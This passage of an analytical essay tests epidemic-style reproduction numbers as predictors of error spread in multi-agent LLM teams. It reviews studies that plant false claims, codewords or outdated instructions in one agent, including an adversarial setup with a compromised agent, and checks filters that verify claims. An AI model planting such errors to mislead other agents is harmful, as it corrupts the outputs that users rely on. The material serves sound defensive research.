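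These were mostly new mistakes made along the way, so the result is little evidence of how far one planted error travels. The star and mesh also used several model calls for every one in the chain. In a second test, which is closer to planting an error, the researchers changed the input number by 15, and the final number moved by 238 in the chain, 247 in the mesh and 444 in the star. Spectral radius doesn't explain this either, because the mesh and the star have the same one. With one model, one task and three layouts, the study can't establish which layout is best, but it does show that a low spectral radius doesn't guarantee accurate output.

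### Adding one link back

Suppose the research agent also reads the approving agent's final report and adopts an error from it with probability 0.9. This turns the row of agents into a loop. An error has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of being passed all the way around the loop, and R is the fifth root of that, 0.9.

The new link doesn't change the first pass of an error that starts with the research agent. The error still has a 66% chance of reaching the approving agent and still affects 3.10 later agents on average, because the link only brings it back to an agent that already has it. The first four generations after the research agent are the same in the row and in the ring, so the difference in R comes from later generations.

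Even a very weak link back has a large effect on R. If the research agent adopted errors from the final report only 1% of the time, an error's chance of surviving a lap would be 0.66%, but R would rise from zero to 0.37. R is the fifth root of that chance because the lap has five steps, and the fifth root of a small number can be fairly large.

The link increases the reach of errors that start late. In the row, an error by the editing agent affects 0.9 others on average, and one by the approving agent affects none. In the ring, an error by either agent affects 3.10 others on average. R therefore reflects a real change in the system, but that change has no effect on the reach of the research agent's errors.

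Kissack and colleagues also prove that when a graph has loops and every arrow has weight one, the spectral radius is exactly one if no two loops share an agent, and above one if at least two do. Adoption probabilities cannot be greater than one, so a system whose loops are all separate cannot have an R above one. A developer waiting for R to cross one would get no warning from such a system, whatever its agents did.

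*How directed is a directed network?* therefore uses the spectral radius to measure how cyclic a network is. This can be informative in a large network with many loops. Kissack and colleagues simulated epileptic seizures, where activity can build up as it circulates, and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the spectral radius and the tendency to seize in networks of 128 points. The correlation fell to 0.77 in networks of 20 points, and most teams of agents are smaller still.

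### Ten adoptions among five agents

Epidemiologists can also use K to calculate the expected total size of an outbreak. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, apply the formula to agents:

expected total = the sum of the entries of (I − K)⁻¹ v

Here v lists which agents have the error at the start, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. When R is below one, (I − K)⁻¹ equals I + K + K² + K³ + …, so the formula adds up the adoptions in every generation. For the row of five, it correctly gives 1 + 3.10 = 4.10 adoptions, including the first.

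In the ring, the formula gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 adoptions among five agents. The first lap accounts for 4.10 of them, the second for 2.42 and the third for 1.43. Every agent that the error reaches after the first lap has already adopted it. The formula assumes that each exposure reaches an agent that has not yet adopted the error, as in the early stage of a large epidemic, but the ring has only five agents. If the adoption probability rose to 0.99, the formula would give 100 adoptions, while the average number of other agents affected would rise only from 3.10 to 3.90.

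Ten is the expected number of outputs that would contain the error if the agents kept revising the report indefinitely and judged the figure afresh each time. That would be useful to someone who had to correct all those drafts, but it doesn't measure how many agents went wrong.

Double counting can happen even without a loop. Suppose each of the five agents reads the outputs of all the agents before it, with a 0.9 chance of adopting the error from each. Several routes now lead to the approving agent, and the formula counts an adoption for each route. It gives a total of 13, although R is zero again. If the exposures are independent, the error affects 3.88 of the four later agents on average.

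A simple simulation avoids the problem. For each arrow, the developer draws at random whether it transmits the error, then counts the agents the error can reach from its starting point along transmitting arrows. Each agent counts once, however many routes lead to it. Averaging over many draws gives the expected downstream reach, with or without loops. Wu and colleagues describe their formula as an approximation and warn that repeated contacts and finite capacity can shift the threshold.

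### A hub and ten workers

Many agent systems have a manager that gives instructions to workers and collects their answers. Suppose there are ten workers. Each adopts an error from the manager with probability 0.5, and the manager adopts an error from any one worker with probability 0.1.

One error in the manager leads to five in the workers, and those five lead to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the manager. The expected number of errors is multiplied by 5 in one generation and by 0.1 in the next, so R, the geometric mean of the two factors, is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. Starting from the manager, the expected generation sizes are 1, 5, 0.5, 2.5 and 0.25, again counting agents that already have the error.

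R is 0.71 wherever the error starts, but an error that starts in the manager affects many more agents than one that starts in a worker. An error in the manager affects five workers on average. An error in a worker has a 10% chance of affecting the manager, and if it does, it then affects an average of 4.5 of the other nine workers. An error in a worker therefore affects 0.1 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.55 other agents on average, about a ninth as many as an error in the manager.

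| System and starting point | R | Further adoptions by the formula | Other agents actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of five, research agent | 0 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Ring of five, research agent | 0.9 | 9 | 3.10 |
| Five agents, each reading all earlier outputs, research agent | 0 | 12.0 | 3.88 |
| Hub with ten workers, manager | 0.71 | 11 | 5 |
| Hub with ten workers, one worker | 0.71 | 1.2 | 0.55 |

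Xie and colleagues found this kind of gap in two real manager-and-worker systems. An error planted in the manager infected every agent, while an error planted in a worker infected 10% to 16% of them.

A developer deciding where to put a fact-checker needs to know how far an error would spread from each agent. R doesn't measure this, because it describes growth over many generations, after the starting point has stopped mattering. In a pipeline that runs once and stops, the spread still depends on where the error starts, so the useful figure is downstream reach, calculated separately for each agent where an error might begin.

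### Where loops come from

Loops are common in agent systems, though. In a debate, agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a revision cycle, a reviewer sends a draft back to its writer. Xie and colleagues set up six popular software frameworks, some with loops and some without. They ran LangChain and MetaGPT strictly forwards. In CrewAI and LangGraph, workers' results went back to a manager, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation.

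Most of these loops run for only a few rounds, and Yu and colleagues draw each model call as a separate point. Three laps of the ring become a row of 15 calls with no loop. R is therefore zero again, although it was 0.9 when each agent was a single point. Any run that ends has an R of zero when drawn this way. Adding up the generations still works, and gives 7.9 outputs containing the error over the three laps, including the first output. Yu and colleagues' method also adds up routes, using measurements of how each agent responds to altered input. It needs no assumption about the long run, and its predictions depend on where the error enters. Across test conditions, these predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect on the final output.

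Shared memory creates loops that a diagram of messages may not show. If a calculation agent saves a wrong figure in a shared store and the research agent later reads it, the error has travelled backwards through the pipeline. Developers can add the store to the graph as another point, with arrows from the agents that write to it and to the agents that read it. Brouwer treats a contaminated water supply in much the same way. Infected people shed pathogens into the water, other people catch the disease by drinking it, and the pathogens die off at their own rate. Deleting or correcting old entries in a memory store is equivalent to pathogens dying off.

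Saved documents can carry an error into later runs. Wu and colleagues note that persistent objects can connect runs that do not overlap in time. Suppose the finished company report goes into a folder, and the research agent in a later run reads it and has a 50% chance of adopting its error. An adopted error has a 66% chance of reaching that run's report, so each later run that reads the old report has a 33% chance of repeating its error. If three runs read each report, one wrong report leads to 0.98 others on average. If four do, it leads to 1.31, and the error can keep spreading from report to report.

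Here R has roughly its usual meaning. The cases are reports instead of agents, every run starts with agents that have not seen the error, and there may be thousands of runs. R would overstate the spread only once many reports contained the error and new runs began reading several of them at once.

To calculate the reproduction number for a real system, we need to know how often later runs read each document and how long an error survives before someone corrects it. These figures are still missing. Wu and colleagues list contact rates, recovery rates, K and R itself as quantities that "require instrumented cluster experiments", meaning experiments that record what each agent session reads from which other session.

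## Does a reproduction number above one predict wide spread in a small team?

Agents that read and answer one another form loops, so their R can be above one. In a large population, when R is above one, a single case can start an outbreak that reaches a large share of people. In a team of six or thirty agents, an R above one is a much less reliable sign of wide spread. The error often dies out by chance after one or two adoptions, and if it does spread further, there are soon no agents left to mislead. Most of the evidence comes from Niu and colleagues, who derived R for a network of agents, simulated the spread of an error among 32 of them, and ran a small experiment with six copies of a real model.

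### Four states for one false claim

Niu and colleagues follow a single false claim through a team. They use each agent's messages to place it in one of four states:

- **absent**: the claim does not appear in the agent's working material, and the agent holds no correction of it
- **received**: the agent has seen the claim but has not asserted it
- **asserted**: the agent states the claim as true, relies on it or passes it on
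- **corrected**: the agent has rejected the claim and still has the evidence against it

Agents move between these states at fixed rates, except that the rate of receiving the claim depends on how many neighbours are asserting it:

| Move | Rate | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| absent to received | varies | a message containing the claim arrives |
| received to asserted | σ | the agent adopts the claim |
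| received to corrected | ν | the agent rejects the claim before passing it on |
| asserted to corrected | γ | the agent withdraws the claim |
| absent to corrected | φ | the agent checks the claim before anyone sends it |
| corrected to absent | ω | the agent loses the correction |

An agent that has received the claim adopts it at rate σ or rejects it at rate ν, so the probability of adoption is σ / (σ + ν). If agents adopt at a rate of one per hour and reject at a rate of two per hour, a third of them adopt. As in the SIR model, an agent that asserts the claim keeps asserting it for 1/γ hours on average. If agents check in advance at rate φ and forget at rate ω, the probability that an agent has no correction when the claim first arrives is ω / (φ + ω). This is one if agents never check in advance, and one half if they check as often as they forget.

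Multiplying these quantities gives the next-generation matrix. For a sender j and a reader i, the entry is

K_ij = (chance that i has no correction) × (adoption probability of i) × (exposures per hour from j to i) × (average hours for which j asserts the claim)

R is the spectral radius of this matrix. Niu and colleagues prove that a small amount of error dies out when R is below one and grows when R is above one. The proof applies to equations that track each agent's probability of being in each state and treat neighbouring agents' states as independent. In an actual run, an agent either asserts the claim or doesn't, so the claim can die out by chance even when R is above one. Niu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat R as a guide to early growth.

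If all agents are alike and each has k two-way links, the formula becomes much simpler:

R = q × τ × k

Here q is the chance that an exposure leads to adoption, allowing for agents that already hold a correction. The factor τ is the number of exposures an asserting agent delivers over each link before it withdraws the claim.

### Enough links to be right, few enough to be safe

Under this formula, removing links lowers R. But agents also use links to compare answers, so a team with too few links will make more mistakes of its own.

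Niu and colleagues measure this benefit with a simple voting model. Each agent works out its own answer, hears one answer from each neighbour and takes the majority view, flipping a coin if there is a tie. All the answers are independent and equally likely to be right. If that likelihood is 65%, an agent with two neighbours ends up right 72% of the time, and one with four neighbours 76%. Accuracy then rises more slowly, to 88.7% with 14 neighbours and 90.1% with 16, so reaching 90% takes 16 links per agent.

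In their example, a team of 32 agents has this target, and τ is 0.12. Whether the team can meet the target and also keep R below one depends on how readily agents adopt errors:

| Adoption chance q | R at 16 links | Links per agent that keep R below one | Links that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | up to 12 | none |

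In the table, every agent has the same number of links, but an uneven network would not help. The spectral radius of a network's table of links is never smaller than the average number of links per agent. If every agent has at least 16 links, the average is at least 16, so R is at least q × τ × 16, the value it takes when every agent has exactly 16. So if q exceeds 0.52, no network of 32 agents meets both requirements.

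The theorem is correct, but I doubt that real teams face this clash in the form it describes, because the two halves of the model assume that agents behave differently. An agent in the voting half weighs a false answer against 16 others, while one in the spreading half adopts the false claim with the same probability however many correct answers it has heard. Niu and colleagues treat the two halves separately and note that their simulations of spread include no voting.

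If agents really did vote, one answer that is certain to be wrong would lower a reader's accuracy from 90.1% to 84.1% with 16 links. That drop of 6 percentage points would add 0.96 wrong answers across 16 readers. With 30 links, accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 93.5%, adding only 0.68 wrong answers across 30 readers. Beyond about a dozen links, each further link would make the team safer against a single bad message as well as more accurate.

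This calculation covers only one round and assumes that the agents' answers are independent, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If neighbours are often wrong together, 16 links may not be enough for 90% accuracy, and perhaps no number would be.

### One message to everyone, or a fixed number of messages

The clash also depends on how much each agent can send. If τ is fixed for each link, an agent with 30 links delivers nearly twice as many exposures as one with 16. A fixed τ suits a group conversation, where one post reaches every member.

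Suppose instead that an asserting agent can deliver only b exposures in total, divided equally among its readers. An agent with 16 readers then delivers b/16 to each, and one with 30 readers delivers b/30. In both cases it causes q × b adoptions on average. If every adopter causes the same expected number of new adoptions, the total grows by that factor in each generation, whoever the adopters are. So

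R = q × b

for any network in which every agent has at least one reader, as Niu and colleagues prove. With b = 1.8 and q = 1/3, R is 0.6 whether agents have 8 links or 30.

Adding links no longer raises R, so the clash disappears and a developer can add as many links as the vote requires. But the vote needs an answer from every neighbour, and an agent with a budget of 1.8 messages can't answer 30. The budget would have to limit the false claim and leave ordinary answers unlimited, which seems an odd way for a team to work. A tighter budget on all messages would limit both the error and the vote.

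Some real systems resemble the fixed budget. A manager that gives each task to one worker sends about the same number of instructions however many workers it has, and an agent that consults one colleague at each step is similar. Anyone who reports that dense teams spread more errors than sparse ones therefore needs to say whether the agents in the dense teams also sent more messages.

### Outbreaks among 32 simulated agents

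To see how a finite team behaves, Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents in networks where each agent had the same number of links, from 8 to 30. They used the three adoption chances in the table above, with either 0.12 exposures per link or a total of 1.8 exposures per sender. They ran each of the 42 combinations 500 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents ever asserted the claim.

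With a fixed number of exposures per link, they found the following:

| Links | Adoption chance q | R | Runs with an outbreak | Standard estimate, 1 − 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/3 | 0.64 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1.20 | 19.6% | 17% |
| 16 | 2/3 | 1.28 | 26.6% | 22% |
| 30 | 2/3 | 2.40 | 58.4% | 58% |

Spread does not change sharply at R = 1. Some outbreaks occur when R is well below 1, and when R is just above 1, the error still does not reach seven agents in about four out of five runs. A developer who took R = 1.20 to predict wide spread would usually be wrong.

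The last column is an estimate from epidemiology. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the chance that one case starts a major epidemic as 1 − 1/R when R is above one, and zero otherwise. Most of the failures to spread happen at the beginning. At R = 1.2, about 45% of first adopters in this model mislead nobody, because they withdraw the claim before any neighbour has adopted it. Those who mislead someone often mislead only one agent, and that agent has the same chance of misleading nobody.

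*Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* (Craft, Beyer and Haydon, 2013), a study of simulated animal disease, also states that when R0 is between one and two, an outbreak has a reasonable chance of either fading out early or spreading widely.

The estimate assumes a very large population, so its close match with 32 agents is partly luck. The threshold for a major epidemic is only seven adopters, which raises the share of runs that count as one. But agents soon start sending the claim to others that have already dealt with it, which lowers the share.

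The chance of a major epidemic also depends on how many agents start with the error, because to prevent one, the chain of cases from every starting agent has to die out. At R = 1.2, the estimated chance rises from 17% with one starting agent to 31% with two and 60% with five. At the same R, a major epidemic is therefore much more likely if several agents read the same faulty document than if one agent makes a mistake by itself.

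Under the fixed budget, R was 1.2 at every number of links when q was 2/3, as the theorem requires. Yet the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 15.8% to 28.2%. A likely reason is that agents with few links waste part of their budget on neighbours that already have the claim. Two teams with the same R can therefore differ considerably in their risk of an outbreak.

In *Critical Mass*, a contribution to ICLR 2026, Jenkins applies a reproduction number (R) to corrupted behaviour that spreads between agents that trust one another. The paper derives conditions under which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail, and supports them with simulations. Simulations can test such conditions only for the agents the modeller assumes, so they don't show how often a real model adopts a false claim, and R depends directly on that rate.

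### Six copies of Grok

Niu and colleagues used a real model, xAI's grok-4.3, in their last experiment. Six copies of it answered 36 questions about fictional situations, each with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source that gave the correct answer, and the six sources had stated reliabilities of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90. The experimenters planted the wrong answer in one copy and let it spread to the others, always displaying it with a reliability of 0.80.

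Each agent made one decision, when the wrong answer first reached it. It could adopt the wrong answer, keep the correct one or say it was unsure. Only agents that adopted the wrong answer passed it on.

The agents formed a ring with two links each, a denser network with four links each, or a complete network in which everyone was linked to all five others. The experimenters measured the first-generation count for all 36 questions and followed 12 of them until the spread ended:

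| Links per agent | First-generation count | Share of exposed agents that adopted | Downstream reach | Average number of generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

More links led to more adoptions in the first generation, but only because more agents received the wrong answer. The chance that an exposed agent adopted it stayed at one third.

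On the complete network, the spread always ended after one generation, even though the first adopter misled 1.667 others on average, which would suggest a growing outbreak. All five other agents heard the wrong answer at once, so every agent that would ever adopt it did so immediately, and the new adopters had nobody left to mislead. Downstream reach stopped at one third, the same as with four links.

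The adoption rate was also not a discovery, because it followed from the reliability numbers shown to the model. In all 420 decisions, the model adopted the wrong answer if its own source had a reliability of 0.74 or 0.78, was unsure at 0.80, and kept the correct answer otherwise. Two of the six numbers are below 0.80, which gives an adoption rate of one third.

You can work out the whole table without calling the model. The two agents with the weakest sources sat next to each other on the ring. If the planted error started beside one of them, that agent adopted it and passed it to the other. If it started on the far side of the ring, both of its neighbours rejected it and it spread no further. With four or five links per agent, the error reached both of the agents with weak sources wherever it started, so reach could not rise further.

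The first-generation count also differs from R in this experiment. Only the two weak agents ever adopt the error from someone else, and each would adopt it from the other. The part of the next-generation matrix that matters is therefore

| | First weak agent has the error | Second weak agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| First weak agent adopts | 0 | 1 |
| Second weak agent adopts | 1 | 0 |

Its spectral radius is exactly one in all three networks because the two weak agents are neighbours in each. So R did not change, while the first-generation count rose by a factor of 2.5 and reach rose from 20% to 33%. The number of agents that would adopt the error limited reach.

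Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of whether the model follows instructions, and make no claim about spontaneous hallucinations. The experiment confirms that extra links create extra exposures. But real messages seldom come with a reliability score, so the results offer little evidence of how an agent would treat an unmarked false figure in another agent's notes.

### Six agents that discuss for five rounds

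An experiment in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* seems to support the threshold. Six agents, built on three different models, answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. With adversarial interference and no defence, the results were:

| Network | R | Cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 4.8 |
| A few agents with most of the links | 1.21 | 5.6 |

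If cascade size means the number of agents involved, errors stayed local when R was below one and reached most of the team when R was above one. That is a far larger share than in an SIR epidemic, where about 22% of the population is eventually infected at an R0 of 1.13.

This R is the average, over agents, of each agent's total probability of adopting claims from the others. A formula calculates those probabilities from the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and their positions in the network, so R is not a count of who misled whom. The paper even gives an R of 0.34 for a single agent working alone, which has no other agent to mislead.

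The round-by-round figures are also hard to reconcile with a threshold at one. In one attack, a single compromised agent planted false claims in the first round, and R was 1.04. False adoption fell from 18.3% to 15.0% between the first and second rounds, although the overall rate of false claims rose over the five rounds. The fully connected network has the most links but ranks second of the three, so the number of links alone doesn't explain the ranking. The paper attributes the highest values, in the third network, to a few well-connected agents that pass false claims to much of the team. Three networks are too few to establish a threshold at one.

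### A threshold that any influence crosses

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of a cascade. Liu studied preferences, such as favoring step-by-step answers over answers that cite evidence, rather than factual errors. Each of three agents had weights for five methods of answering. In each round, each agent wrote two answers using different methods, and one of the other agents chose the better one. A program then raised the winning method's weight by 8% and lowered the losing method's by 4%.

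Liu measured the judge's influence on the agent by how far the weights had moved after 20 rounds, relative to their size at the start. Liu put these influences in a matrix and set every diagonal entry to one to represent each agent's tendency to keep its own preferences. Liu then treated a spectral radius above one as the sign of a cascade.

The ones on the diagonal make this test almost impossible to fail. Take two agents that barely affect each other:

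| | Influence of A | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|
| On A | 1 | 0.01 |
| On B | 0.01 | 1 |

If both agents start with a preference of strength 1, the matrix turns each into 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The spectral radius is therefore 1.01, and the test reports a cascade. Without the ones on the matrix's diagonal, the radius would be 0.01, and the influence would vanish almost immediately. In general, two agents with influences a and b on each other have a spectral radius of 1 + √(ab), which is above one whenever both influences are positive.

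In an epidemic, a one on the diagonal would mean that every patient causes one new case in themselves per generation. An agent that keeps its preference has not converted anyone, just as a patient who is still ill is not a new case.

Liu's own figures change in the same way:

| Agents | Influences between agents | Spectral radius with the ones | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of DeepSeek-chat | 0.143 to 0.304 | 1.391 | 0.391 |
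| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude | 0.118 to 0.185 | 1.296 | 0.296 |

Liu acknowledges the problem, calls the threshold "nearly tautological" for fully connected networks, and recommends removing the ones in future work. Liu also maintains that the division into cascading and non-cascading systems still holds after this change. However, it doesn't hold under the ordinary epidemic threshold, because 0.391 and 0.296 are both well below one.

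The influences may not reflect the judges' preferences at all. Liu measures influence as the distance an agent's weights move, which is positive whichever direction they move. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the average influence was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the real judges in the mixed team. The coin-flip matrix had a spectral radius of about 1.19, which is also above the cascade threshold of one.

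Liu also reports that the same three DeepSeek agents suppress preferences when linked in a chain but let them cascade when fully connected. The two results come from different measures. For the chain, Liu multiplied the influences along the path, for example 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055, and a product of fractions always shrinks. For the full network, Liu calculated the reproduction number from a matrix with ones on the diagonal, which always gives a value above one.

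The only direct test of the full network was a single run of 20 rounds. The variety of methods the agents used, measured by the entropy of their weights, fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. The weights started out equal, which is when variety is greatest, so any change in them, even a random one, would have reduced it.

A few days later, Liu (2026) revisited the spectral-radius claim in *The Contagion Tensor* by comparing connected agents with isolated ones. The difference was no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.59). Liu now calls the original claim "sub-critical" and concludes that connecting the agents did not measurably increase their influence, even though the spectral radius had been 1.402.

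## What happens when researchers plant an error in an agent system?

It is hard to measure how readily agents adopt errors in an ordinary run, because nobody knows in advance which statement will turn out to be false. Researchers therefore insert a false statement themselves and track it. The error reaches every agent in some experiments and hardly spreads in others. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers put the error and whether the agents could check it.

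### How to plant an error and follow it

For the company report described earlier, an experiment would go like this:

1. Choose one false statement that the agents could check, such as sales of $48 million when the accounts show $40 million.
2. Insert it at a known agent, for example in the research agent's notes.
3. Run the same task with and without the change, keeping everything else the same.
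4. Label each agent's output according to whether it adopts the error.
5. Repeat with many tasks and several random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices.
6. Report the share of agents that hold the error after each round.

The change should be small. Yu and colleagues ask for "a minimal fluent edit" to a concrete entity, relation, date or quantity, with unrelated content left alone. A clumsier edit might make agents more cautious for reasons unrelated to the false fact.

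Where researchers plant the error determines what an agent can do about it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the experimenters change a tool call after the agent has written it, so that a request about London becomes one about Manchester. The agent can't reject the wrong city and can only notice that the answer looks odd. If the error were planted in another agent's notes instead, an agent reading them could question it before using it, so the two experiments would measure different things.

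Two runs of the same task can differ even when nobody has planted an error, so researchers need to repeat them. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In ChatDev, a team of agents that designs, writes and tests software, delaying one message by a second made runs 59 seconds longer on average, but only about 7 seconds longer in the median case. A single pair of runs could therefore be misleading. Comparing clean runs with each other would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. To show that agents misled one another, researchers also need runs in which the agents see the error but cannot communicate, because even a well-matched clean run can't show this.

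Errors are easy to mislabel. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores a study of three agents planning a trip, in which the judging model had attributed mistakes to agents that were only reporting them. Labelling is even harder when an error changes form as agents rewrite it.

### Adoption with and without contrary evidence

An agent that adopts an error may have ignored contrary evidence, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases in 1,191 runs of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Each run had a single agent, so the study measures adoption rather than spread. The researchers planted an error only if the same model had already solved the task without it and the agent could have found contrary evidence before relying on it. They did not count it as adoption when an agent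 used a disputed value only to check it.

| Planted fault | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|
| A return flight dated before the outbound flight | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong version of an ordered item | 47 of 58 |
| A booking change that failed but that the system reported as successful | 101 of 141 |
| The wrong type of payment | 89 of 150 |

The impossible return date is striking because the message containing it also gave the outbound date. By contrast, of the 101 runs that adopted the failed booking change, there were 57 in which the agent never saw contrary evidence, 27 in which it saw the evidence only after relying on the error, and only 17 in which it had the evidence first.

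Whether an agent saw the evidence depended on whether it looked at the booking again. GPT-5.6 Luna did so before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, and adopted the error once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, and adopted the error in all 30 of its runs. When the researchers removed an interface cue to reread the booking, adoption rose from 76 of 115 matched runs to all 115. A developer therefore can't assume that the adoption probability measured for one error holds for another error, another model or even another wording of the same tool.

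### Fitting an epidemic model to a codeword

Xie and colleagues tried to estimate adoption for whole teams. Their model gives each agent i a probability s_i(t) of holding the error at round t, and updates it as follows:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

The decay parameter δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in one round. The adoption parameter β is the chance that one adopting source persuades a reader in one round. The term f_i(t) is the chance that at least one source succeeds:

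f_i(t) = 1 − the product, over all agents j that i reads, of (1 − β × s_j(t))

Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and an agent with a 40% chance of holding the error reads one colleague who certainly holds it. The agent's chance of holding the error in the next round is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%.

When few agents hold the error, the model's long-run growth factor is about 1 − δ + β × ρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the workflow graph with every arrow given weight one. The error therefore grows if β × ρ is larger than δ, and Xie and colleagues define their warning criterion as

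R = β × ρ / δ

This resembles R0 = β / γ in the SIR model, with decay taking the place of recovery.

They fitted β and δ to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The planted item was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if the exact codeword appeared in its output. The table adds the spectral radius and R, calculated from the layouts they describe:

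| Layout | β | δ | ρ | R | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | undefined | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 59 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 74 | 82% |

The last row has a range because each of the four possible links back existed with probability 0.3.

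The decay rates are near zero partly because of the experiment's design. Agents have no reason to retract a meaningless codeword. Once all five agents had produced it, the researchers counted all five as holding it for the remaining rounds, which rules out any later decay. Calculating R then means dividing by a tiny decay rate that five rounds of data can hardly estimate. For the layout where all agents read each other, fitting the same data with a slightly different formula for f_i gives β = 0.39 and δ = 0.020, which raises R from 59 to 78.

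Xie and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend checking whether β × ρ exceeds δ when δ is close to zero. But if δ is exactly zero, every graph with a loop meets this condition, however rarely agents adopt anything. The one-way chain doesn't meet it, because the chain has no loop and so ρ is zero. The criterion therefore predicts that adoption in the chain will shrink by 0.5% per round, but the codeword reached 92% of agents. If each agent in a row of five copied the codeword from the one before with probability 0.96, coverage would also be about 92%, without any epidemic threshold.

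The close match between the fitted curves and the data is also weak support for the model, because each fit adjusts two parameters to four points. Each fit also assumes that every agent starts at the same level of adoption, although the experimenters had given the codeword to only one agent.

### An outdated notice in six frameworks

In their main test of ordinary errors, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent a believable but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. They ran the test in each of the six frameworks described earlier, with teams of three or four agents. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the outdated information by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% of agents had.

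The layouts differed mainly in how fast the notice spread. In the two chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In LangGraph, where a manager directs workers, it reached most of the team by the second step. In the two group conversations, it reached everyone within three steps. Some teams had a reviewer or quality checker, and those agents adopted the notice too.

The researchers put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions, which tell a model its role and how to behave. Developers train models to follow these instructions, so the first agent was obeying an order more than making a mistake. The other agents received the notice in ordinary messages, but from an agent that treated it as true. The agents also couldn't check the notice against general knowledge, because it was about an internal data source.

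Another test in the same paper suggests how much the instructions mattered. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, except with MetaGPT on maths problems, where it did so in 47% of runs. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used different claims, and one counts agents while the other counts final outputs. Still, the 100% figure applies best to a stale instruction that a developer forgot to remove, and is clearly not a general rate at which teams spread mistakes.

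In the two frameworks with a manager, a notice planted in the manager reached every agent, but one planted in a worker reached only 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. These worker figures are oddly low, since one adopter in a team of four is already 25%. Either the count leaves out the worker that received the notice, or that worker often produced nothing based on it, perhaps because the manager never called on it.

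Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds. They found 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, compared with 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. These figures measure how much contaminated work a correction has to repair. That amount would grow with delay even if late corrections always succeeded, so the figures don't show that agents resist late corrections.

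### Checking every claim on the way

The remedy in the same paper is a program that reads each message before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims already confirmed. The program passes on claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the program returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the evidence and a request to rewrite.

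Many claims are neither supported nor contradicted, and the program has three settings for handling them. The fastest setting passes them on with a warning label. The balanced setting checks those from influential agents, such as managers. The strict setting checks them all, using another model and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

The main results, with costs in tokens (the word fragments that models process), were:

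| Defence | Final output free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

These averages include falsehoods that the researchers disguised as official instructions, which agents reviewing their own messages seldom caught. Plain false claims reached fewer final outputs even without a defence. In MetaGPT, they reached about 21% of final outputs with no defence, 4% with the fastest setting and none with the strict setting, which used about three times as many tokens as the fastest. The strict setting would presumably do worse on claims that the knowledge base doesn't cover.

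Detection alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that holds messages back, 3% of final outputs were free of the error, compared with 2% with no defence. This version also used more tokens than any other partial version they tried.

The warning criterion also worked poorly when the defence was on. In LangGraph, the defence's fastest setting cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ fell from 0.08 to zero, so R, which had been about 9, became undefined. In all four defended cases that Xie and colleagues report, β × ρ was still larger than δ, which predicts growth, yet coverage ended between 4% and 18%. The fall in β was informative by itself. Xie and colleagues call R a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor, which seems right.

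### Errors that shrink along a chain

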